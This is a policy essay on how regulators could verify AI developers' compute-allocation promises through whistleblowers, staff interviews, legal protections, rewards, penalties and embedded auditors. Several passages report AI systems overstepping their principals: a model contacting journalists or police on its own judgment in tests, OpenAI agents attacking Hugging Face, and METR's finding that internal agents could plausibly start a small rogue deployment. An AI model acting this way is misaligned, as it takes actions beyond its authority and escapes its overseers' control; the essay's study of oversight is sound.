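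It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because one source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI still had three years left when it closed the team. The announcement also said the company expected many teams to contribute, so compute used by other teams might have counted.

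Because the promise was based on OpenAI's compute in July 2023, it covered a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled annually, as Epoch AI estimates it did from the end of 2023, 20% of the July 2023 total would be 5% of the company's compute a year later. If the company provided 5% of the original total each year, the team's share at that point would be just over 1%. An employee could know exactly how many chips the team had and still be unable to prove a breach. A rule that defined the total, the period and the work that counted would have let the same witnesses make a much stronger accusation.

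Six insiders talked to Kahn despite fearing that they would lose their jobs, their OpenAI shares, or both, and they stayed anonymous for that reason. OpenAI's exit agreements said it could take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and would change the agreements. If all six sources had belonged to the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, about a quarter of the team would have talked to a reporter, far more than expected at a rate of 2% a year.

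But they had no law to help them and no regulator to tell, and the public heard about the shortage more than ten months after the promise. The accounts also came out at the same time, after Leike had resigned and the team no longer existed, as one would expect if people wait for somebody else to speak first. Kahn reported no figure for the compute the team received, so the accounts could show a large shortfall but couldn't have distinguished a 25% share from a 22% one.

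OpenAI's case is also better evidence about a floor than about a ceiling. Safety researchers who get less compute than a rule requires will notice because they can't run their experiments, and they have a strong reason to complain. When a company exceeds its capabilities ceiling, the researchers who know the most about it are the ones getting the extra chips, so they have less reason to complain. Under the 70/25/5 rule, a company that wanted extra research compute would do better to take it from external inference than from safety, because few customers would notice that 50,000 of 700,000 chips were missing.

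### When AI systems do the research

The number of potential witnesses could fall quickly as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, take over more of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If agents replaced people instead of adding to them, and a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, a project that once needed 50 people would need about 12. If each person had a 2% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from 64% to 22%. OpenAI's figure doesn't show that its agents are replacing staff in this way.

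Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as company leaders, data-centre workers and those who oversee the AI systems. Researchers and engineers are the least likely to remain, but they are the main witnesses to mislabelled compute. Data-centre workers can't tell what a rack of machines is computing by looking at it. Scher notes that a secret project today needs scarce human experts as well as compute, but may need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research.

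AI systems might report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. Some models have already behaved a little like this. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model sometimes contacted journalists or law enforcement about apparent serious wrongdoing, when it had the tools to do so and was instructed to act boldly.

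A company could train this behaviour away, or never add it. Baker and colleagues reply that whoever did so could report the company. This helps, but it may add only two or three people to *n*. The company could instead block the model's outgoing messages, so the model would need a channel to the regulator that the company didn't control.

Copies of a model given the same evidence will tend to make the same judgement, so they shouldn't be counted as independent insiders. If one overlooks a breach, the others probably will too. Copies working on different tasks would see different evidence, but the company could give each a harmless explanation for its part of the work. A model is also easier to deceive than an employee who hears company gossip.

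False alarms could be just as troublesome. If a developer ran 100 million agent sessions a year and one in 100,000 produced a mistaken report, the regulator would receive 1,000 mistaken reports a year. It seems better to treat an AI system's report as a reason to examine particular records than as testimony. But Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A regulator could therefore demand access to agents' work that it would hesitate to demand from human researchers.

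### Asking everyone instead of waiting for a volunteer

The leak calculations so far depend on someone deciding to come forward. Routine interviews would remove the need for that decision, because an outside interviewer would regularly ask every employee in a relevant role how the company used its compute. Answering honestly would take less courage than making a report, since the employee would not have to start the conversation.

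Interviews could help most when few people know about a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five insiders has a 2% chance of reporting the breach unprompted in a given year, but a 10% chance of revealing it when an interviewer asks directly. If the interviewer speaks to all five, the chance that at least one reveals the breach is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with about 10% if the regulator waits a year for someone to come forward. Further rounds of interviews would add less than the formula suggests, since someone who has lied once has a reason to keep lying.

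An interviewer who chose a tenth of the staff at random would, on average, meet only one of the five insiders every two rounds. It would be better to interview everyone who schedules jobs, approves compute budgets or prepares the declaration, plus a random sample of researchers. The company might leave someone off its staff list or send an impostor. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose checking people's publications and social media, and testing whether interviewees have the knowledge their job requires.

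To keep the meetings confidential, Baker and colleagues suggest holding them in a building that the verifier controls, near the company's offices, and making every visit the same length. If whistleblowers stayed longer than other employees, managers could identify them from a calendar. The company and the verifier would agree in advance on which subjects the interviewer could raise, so that employees could describe a possible violation without handing over code or models.

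Good interview questions would ask employees for specific facts. An interviewer could ask a research lead how many chips the team used last month, then check the answer against the company's declaration, the job records and colleagues' answers. A general question such as "Is your company complying?" invites a rehearsed answer. An employee who answers a specific question accurately can expose a breach without knowing about it. Employees who do know would have to agree on a false story and remember it in detail, though a small group with time to prepare might manage that.

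Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. As a cheaper measure, he suggests having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. He expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It could still make it harder for an honest employee to stay silent, since they would have to sign a false statement or explain why they refused. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

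A regulator also has to be able to use what employees say. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards, partly by talking to staff. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

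Those terms apply to publication, and the pilot does not enforce limits on compute. A similar condition on reports to a regulator would be a serious weakness, because a company that was cheating could refuse to confirm what its employees had said. Requiring independent evidence is more reasonable, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. If an employee who schedules jobs tells the interviewer that a research team's jobs are labeled as inference, the interviewer, or a colleague with access to the company's systems, can check the records, provided they can do so before the company changes them.

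## Legal protection, rewards and penalties

Suppose an engineer at the example company reports that a research team's jobs are labeled as inference. The engineer's legal risk depends on where they work, who receives the report and, most of all, whether the company has broken a law. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that sets what share of its compute a developer may use for each purpose. Most whistleblower laws don't cover reports of a broken promise, such as a company using 10% of its compute for capabilities R&D after promising to stay below 5%.

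### What counts as a protected report

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes American whistleblower law as a patchwork. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only people who report violations of law.

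California has gone further than most states with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes two ways the state protects AI company staff. The general labour code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 adds protection for reports of danger, even when nobody has broken a law, but only if the employee's job is to assess or manage risk and the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

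An engineer who schedules jobs probably doesn't count as risk staff, and a mislabelled experiment falls far short of the 50-death threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have let any employee of a large developer report a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans. New York's ordinary labour law matters more for the engineer because it already protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer broke no law.

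The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply a similar standard nationwide. It would cover reports of any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, and of any failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It would also protect former employees and contractors, which matters because contractors often build and maintain data centres.

Federal courts have applied the same phrase to government employees for decades. They look at how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe. An employee who warned that a hidden model could break out of its test environment might well qualify, especially after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Someone who reported 50,000 chips running small experiments would find it much harder to name a specific danger.

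Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees who report breaches of the AI Act, if their contracts fall under EU law. They can report to the European AI Office through an online tool. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks such as loss of control. The promise also covers staff outside Europe, but an American employee might not be able to enforce it in court.

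| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who may receive the report | Protection when no law sets a compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 and labour code | In force | State and federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Only for risk staff who report a catastrophic danger |
| New York's RAISE Act and labour law | RAISE starts on 1 January 2027; the labour law is in force | Supervisors and public bodies | Only if the breach creates a substantial and specific danger |
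| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | The employer, national authorities, the AI Office | Unlikely, because the AI Act doesn't limit how companies divide compute |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not yet law | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Only if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

A US compute-allocation rule would solve most of this problem. Breaching it would violate federal law, so California's labour code would protect the engineer even if Congress never passed the whistleblower bill. Employees in states with weaker laws would still need the bill or a similar clause in the rule.

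### How a voluntary promise could become enforceable

A company can also make its own promise legally binding, sometimes without meaning to, by including it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. If the example company wrote its 70/25/5 split into its framework, exceeding the 5% would violate state law, and any of its employees in California could safely report it. Unfortunately, this gives a cautious company a reason to leave the split out.

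Securities law might help when a company sells shares to the public. If the company publishes compute figures that it knows are false and that matter to investors, its employees can report suspected securities fraud. But if the company only mislabelled the chips, its lawyers could argue that the total spending was correct.

The government could also write a compute share into its contracts with AI companies. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when a contractor cheats it, and keep part of the money recovered. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions this law as a separate route for AI whistleblowers. The person suing would have to show that a false statement about the compute share mattered to the government's decision to pay, so the contract should say plainly that compliance with the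 share matters to that decision.

### Confidentiality and retaliation

AI companies protect their methods with confidentiality agreements, and some have used them to discourage criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues say the law would have given him little help.

The Senate bill would bar employers from using contracts to remove employees' right to report, and from forcing a retaliation dispute into private arbitration before the employee sought help from the Labor Department or a court. Existing federal law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who disclosed job records to expose a broken promise might therefore have no defence against a trade-secret claim.

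Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects people who go to the press. To be protected, the half-dozen insiders who described OpenAI's shortage of safety compute to Kahn would have had to tell a regulator or a member of Congress instead. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in some cases, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

Proving retaliation is often the hardest part. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that speaking up is dangerous.

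The Senate bill would adopt the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. A dismissed employee would have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs.

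Getting a remedy could take a long time. The employee must first complain to the Labor Department and can go to court only if the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days. Few people would enjoy returning to a team whose managers they had accused. The prospect of a remedy may persuade someone who already wants to report, but most employees will still prefer to remain anonymous.

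SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to the person who made a report. This works better for a hazard that hundreds of people can see than for a false declaration that only five people know about, because the company can probably guess which of the five reported it. An employee in that position would do better to go straight to the regulator, which could begin with a routine inspection and not disclose the reason for it.

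### Paying for reports

Legal protection at best returns employees to where they started, while a reward can leave them better off. The main model for rewards is the whistleblower programme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run since 2011. When original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the person who supplied it between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an issue brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, though some of those cases would presumably have come to light anyway.

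There is better evidence that rewards bring in useful reports. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct study of False Claims Act lawsuits, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and that the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional cases weren't mostly baseless.

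Britain's financial regulators were more sceptical in 2014, when they reported finding no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. The American study came later and had better data. None of this research covers AI companies. Their employees may care more about the danger than the money, but a reward could still help them to risk a well-paid job.

Congress is considering a similar programme for chip smuggling, which inspectors also struggle to detect. Lawfare describes how the research firm TechInsights discovered that the chipmaker TSMC had apparently produced a processor for Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. By the time TSMC told the US authorities, millions of chips had reached China. The case for paying insiders is stronger for mislabelled training runs than for smuggling, because outsiders have nothing comparable to the chip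 that TechInsights examined.

The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report violations of export controls 10–30% of the fines collected. They could report anonymously through a lawyer, although the Commerce Department could require their names before paying. The department would have to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible, and open an investigation if it was. According to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House.

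The bill pays only for information that people provide without being asked by an official. An employee who revealed a breach in a routine interview would therefore get no reward, although interviews may be the best way to reach the few people who know. A law on compute allocation should also reward honest answers in interviews.

The bill also restricts awards for compliance and internal audit staff, who might otherwise profit from problems that they are paid to fix. One exception lets them qualify once they have reported internally and waited 120 days. For compute limits, these staff could be the people who prepare the company's declaration. A shorter wait would make more sense, because the hidden training run described earlier would finish in 90 days.

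The bill rewards only information the department doesn't already have, so a second person with the same story may get nothing. This gives each insider a reason to report before a colleague does. It could weaken insiders' tendency to stay silent together, which made the simple model of leaks too optimistic. If several people report together, they split the award equally.

The award depends on the size of the fine. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 10–30% share of one maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake, and a 10% award would match that only if the government collected a fine of about $20 million. A $10 billion fine, by contrast, would bring a single employee $1 billion to $3 billion. Someone might then keep quiet while the breach grew, hoping for a larger award. The chip bill discourages this slightly by making timeliness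 a factor in the award, but a cap would be simpler.

Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people submitted more than 14,000 of them. The chip bill requires people who want an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and it removes protection from anyone who knowingly reports something false. The department could also stop accepting reports from a person whose earlier ones weren't credible.

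False reports will probably be honest mistakes more often than lies, because an employee who sees only one team's chips can't know the company's total. The law should protect anyone who reports with a reasonable belief, as the federal whistleblower bill would, and leave the regulator to check the records. If those records exist, a false report about compute takes less work to investigate than many other false reports. The greater danger is that a regulator with few staff takes months to look at a good report because it is sorting through bad ones.

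### How large a penalty would have to be

A company that cares only about its expected profit will cheat unless:

chance of paying the penalty × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose the example company expects a hidden 5% to bring it $5 billion, which is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the company has a 50% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty must exceed $10 billion for the expected cost to be greater than the gain.

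The chance that somebody reports the breach makes a large difference. The table uses the simple model of leaks, again at 2% a year, and assumes that every report leads to a penalty.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year | Penalty needed to deter a $5 billion gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 98% | over $5.1 billion |
| 50 | 64% | over $7.9 billion |
| 5 | 10% | over $52 billion |

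The last figure is more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If routine interviews raised the chance of exposure among five insiders from 10% to 41%, as in the earlier example, a penalty of about $12 billion would be enough. Raising the chance of exposure seems far better than threatening a fine that no company could pay.

Not every report will lead to a penalty, though, because the regulator has to find proof, win in court and collect the money. If it managed this half the time, the penalties in the table would have to double.

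Current fines are tiny by comparison. If SB 53 applied to the company's compute declarations, and California treated each false fortnightly declaration as one violation, a year of cheating would produce 26 violations and a maximum fine of $26 million. At a 50% chance of paying, the expected cost would be $13 million, or about 0.3% of the gain. But if a law counted every mislabelled chip as a violation, the same ceiling of $1 million per violation would allow a fine of $50 billion. A compute law therefore has to carefully define what counts as one violation, as well as set the fine.

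The EU can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. A company would need annual turnover of about $333 billion for a 3% fine to reach $10 billion. The EU bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is smaller relative to current turnover for a company that is growing quickly.

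The required penalty falls if the government can also take away what the company gained. With a 50% chance of being caught, a company that would lose its entire $5 billion gain needs to face only another $5 billion in fines. There is some precedent for this in AI. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had built with improperly used customer photos. A regulator could order a developer to delete a model from a hidden training run, but the researchers would still know what they had learned from their experiments.

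The condition also assumes that the company values everything in dollars. Real companies would worry about losing customers and staff as well, so a smaller fine might be enough to deter them. But some executives believe that whoever automates AI research first will pull far ahead. If they think a hidden 5% could decide who gets there first, the gain may look much larger than $5 billion, and they may expect to be too powerful or too useful to punish by the time anyone catches them. I think this is one of the best reasons to prefer early detection over enormous fines.

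### Punishing executives and taking away chips

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the people who decide to cheat may already have received their bonuses. Personal liability gives those people a direct reason not to cheat. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A compute law could require the same two officers to certify each compute declaration.

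Volkswagen's diesel fraud cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs, and American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. The threat of such penalties didn't prevent the fraud, presumably because those involved didn't expect to be caught.

A signature also deters only people who know the declaration is false. If five employees mislabel the chips and hide it from the chief executive who signs, prosecutors will struggle to prove a wilful offence. The law could require signers to make specified checks first, such as comparing the declaration with the job records, and punish those who skip them.

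Severe personal penalties can also deter insiders who helped break the limits from coming forward. US competition authorities address a similar problem by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and cooperates. Making the same offer to individuals would give everyone in a small group reason to fear that someone else would confess first.

Chips may be a better currency for punishment than dollars, because the regulator wouldn't need to estimate what the hidden research was worth. Suppose the company forfeits a certain number of future capabilities chip-hours for each one it hid. If those hours are equally valuable to it, then:

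chip-hours forfeited for each one hidden > 1 ÷ chance of paying the penalty

If the chance of being caught is 50%, the company must lose more than two chip-hours for each one it hid. For hiding 50,000 chips for a year, it would lose at least two years of its normal allowance, or at least ten years if the chance is 10%. The regulator should set the penalty as a share of the allowance, since a fixed number of chip-hours would soon become trivial for a company whose fleet quadruples every year. The ratio of lost to hidden chip-hours would also have to be higher than these figures, because research time now is worth more than research time later.

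Cutting off the company's chip supply would be more drastic. The Commerce Department already does something similar to foreign companies by restricting exports to those on its Entity List. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it added seven companies in November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Export controls don't normally stop an American company from buying chips at home, so using this penalty against a US developer would probably require a new law. The penalty would also hurt customers if the developer had to turn them away. Removing the research allowance while leaving the inference chips alone would avoid most of that harm, but it would work only if auditors could check that the company obeyed this time.

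### Who could impose the rule

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require companies to pace AI development with almost no further preparation. Commenters on its proposal objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation. One examined the two laws a president would most likely try.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions during a national emergency over a threat that comes at least partly from abroad. The powers mostly concern property in which foreigners have an interest. These limits make the law poorly suited to controlling how an American company divides its compute between serving customers and running experiments. The Supreme Court has also read the law narrowly, ruling by six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

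The Defense Production Act looks more promising, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. The commenter argued that Congress designed it to make factories produce more, and that using it to slow research would reverse that purpose. A government lawyer could reply that a 70% floor for external inference does allocate a scarce resource. It would still be a novel use, and a court could easily block it. President Biden used the same act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but that order only required them to provide information, and President Trump revoked it in 2025.

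Even if the courts agreed, the penalties would be poorly suited to AI developers. A wilful breach of an allocation order under the act carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Executives might fear prison, but the fine would be trivial for the company. A lasting allocation rule therefore seems to need a new statute with its own penalties.

The commenter estimated that this would take four to six years, including one or two for an agency to write the detailed rules and more for lawsuits. Others pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Either is possible, depending on how frightened Congress is. Congress could save time by putting the shares and definitions in the statute itself. Agencies can also move quickly once they have the authority, as the Commerce Department did in November when it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted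 chips in overseas data centres.

Congress is not close to passing an allocation rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its main bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to independent review. The original version would also replace the frontier safety laws in California and New York. If it replaced the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53, employees could lose some protection before Congress had provided anything better. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's authors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models.

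The two whistleblower bills will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, tried to fast-track it in late September, and Legal 500 still listed it as pending in November. He had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but neither Grassley's bill nor the Stop Stealing our Chips Act was among them. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety laws (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), although a Republican president could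 veto those laws.

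## Auditors inside the company

A tip about mislabelled jobs is only useful if somebody can check it against the company's records. Auditors already working inside the company could do that within hours, and they could also find breaches that no employee has reported. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside evaluators under partly similar arrangements, though these evaluators study the dangers of AI models rather than how the companies divide their compute.

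### An audit step by step

Suppose auditors want to check the example company's declaration for the last quarter. They begin with its list of chips and the records of its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. For each job, the records should show who started it, which code it ran, how many chips it used and for how long, and how the company declared it. The auditors should copy the records directly from the scheduler, because a spreadsheet the company prepares could leave jobs out. They should also copy them every day, so that nobody can alter the quarter's records before the audit starts.

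Next, the auditors compare the list of chips with contracts, delivery records and electricity bills, and balance the compute account. They need to get these documents from the suppliers, as the case of Wirecard shows. In June 2020 the German payments company admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its books for about a decade. For several of those years, EY reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An auditor who accepts the example company's own copy of a cloud contract takes the same risk.

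A balanced account doesn't show that the labels are right, so the auditors also have to look at individual jobs. They pick 200 chip-hours at random and look up the job that was running in each. A job that used 1,000 chips for a week is then about 1,000 times as likely to come up as one that used a single chip for a week, so the company can't hide a large project among thousands of tiny jobs.

The auditors then read each sampled job's code, data and output to check whether the job meets the conditions for the heading the company declared it under. If they can't tell from the records, they can rerun part of the job.

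Auditors interview the person who started a computing job and the manager who approved it separately, before the two can agree on an answer. If a researcher says that a run tested a safety method, but the team's notes compare the run's scores with those of the company's next flagship model, the researcher has to explain the discrepancy.

Many discrepancies will be innocent, because engineers copy old settings and forget to change the label. The auditors can check other jobs from the same team and the same weeks to see whether the discrepancy is a mistake or part of a pattern. They then move the misdeclared chip-hours to the right heading and recalculate the shares. The sample gives only a rough idea of the problem's size. If 3 of the 200 jobs are mislabelled, the best estimate is 1.5% of compute, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, or from 3,000 chips to 43,000.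 A regulator would need a wider search before setting a penalty.

### Recognising a mislabelled job

Drawing a mislabelled job is easier than noticing that the label is false. The chance that an audit does both at least once is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − mislabelled share × chance of recognition)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of samples. If the example company mislabels 2% of its compute, or 20,000 chips, a sample of 200 will contain four such jobs on average and at least one with 98% probability. If the auditors recognise a mislabelled job only a quarter of the time, the chance of detection falls to 63%.

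| Mislabelled share | Auditors recognise every mislabelled job | They recognise 25% | They recognise 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | over 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 2% | 98% | 63% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 22% | 5% |

Auditors can make up for poor recognition by sampling more jobs, but each job takes time to examine. With 25% recognition, they would need about 600 jobs to have a 95% chance of detecting the 2%. If an expert needs half a day per job, a team of six would take a little over three weeks to examine 200 jobs and ten weeks to examine 600. With 5% recognition, the team would need to examine about 3,000 jobs, which would take a year.

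Examining more jobs may not help at all, because the formula applies only if each mislabelled job gives the auditors an independent chance of catching the company. A company that set out to cheat would probably design one good disguise and use it for every job. If the auditors have a 25% chance of being able to see through that disguise, the chance of detection is about 25% whether they examine 200 jobs or 20,000.

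A clean result is also less reassuring if auditors often fail to recognise mislabelled jobs. If they recognise every mislabelled job and find none among 200, they can be 95% confident that the company mislabelled less than 1.5% of its compute. If they have an independent one-in-four chance of recognising each one, they can rule out only shares above about 6% with the same confidence, and 6% is more than the whole capabilities allowance.

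The auditors therefore need to know how often they recognise mislabelled jobs. A regulator could find out by having trusted engineers plant capabilities experiments under false labels and counting how many the auditors notice. It could also direct the auditors to the headings where disguise is easiest. A capabilities experiment can look very much like safety research, but less like external inference, because no outside account requested it. If all 20,000 mislabelled chips are among the 250,000 that the company declares as safety research, they make up 8% of that heading. Auditors who sample 200 jobs from that heading would then have a 98% chance of catching at least one mislabelled job, even if they recognise only 25% of those they see. The company could respond by labelling the experiments as external inference instead, but the auditors would be more likely to recognise them there.

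### What AI reviewers could add

AI systems could read every job instead of a sample. Suppose the company runs a million jobs of equal size in a quarter and mislabels 20,000 of them. An AI reviewer that recognised a quarter of the mislabelled jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would raise 5,000 correct alarms and 9,800 false ones. About one in three of the flagged jobs would be mislabelled, compared with one in fifty in a random sample, so the human auditors would waste much less time. But a disguise that fooled the AI reviewer would probably work for all 20,000 jobs.

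Auditors have already worked inside an AI company, with mixed results. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

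An allocation audit would ask narrower questions, such as whether a job trained a model, and AI reviewers may answer those more reliably. But the auditors shouldn't rely on a model from the company they are auditing, since the company could train it to overlook certain jobs. Using a competitor's model would raise fears about trade secrets, unless it ran on isolated machines. The AI Futures Project points out that AI reviewers have an advantage over people in protecting secrets, because auditors can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards.

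### Levels of access

Auditors' work depends on what the company lets them see. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report, a draft internal review of it and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Even limited access can therefore expose an error if the company hands over the evidence containing it.

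| Access | What auditors get | What they could check about compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered questions | Selected documents, written answers, arranged interviews | Whether the company's figures agree with one another |
| Model testing | The same, plus access to internal models | Little more, because a model's behaviour doesn't show how many chips it used |
| Employee-level accounts | Internal documents, code and tools | Individual jobs, if the accounts include the scheduler's records |
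| Embedded staff | The same, plus a desk in the office and daily contact with employees | Jobs and the explanations for them, with quick follow-up |

"Employee-level" access varies widely, because many employees can't see the company's total compute or the finance department's contracts. An allocation auditor would need the combined access of an engineer who runs the cluster, a research lead and an accountant. The AI Futures Project describes a further level, at which auditors use their own equipment to measure how the company uses its compute.

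The most ambitious test of the lower levels so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR didn't audit how the companies divided their compute.

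The companies couldn't veto the public report, but each could quietly leave the project at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

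It may have been reasonable for METR to accept these terms to get four companies to cooperate, and it was unusually open about them, but they would make an allocation audit ineffective. A company that had exceeded its ceiling could withdraw before anyone reported it, and the public wouldn't know whether it left because of a breach or a scheduling problem. Under a binding rule, withdrawing from the audit would itself have to count as a breach.

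### What Anthropic has agreed to

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development, according to a passage reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

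Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. It adds that METR may publicly criticise the redactions but not reveal the redacted material. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower task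 and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

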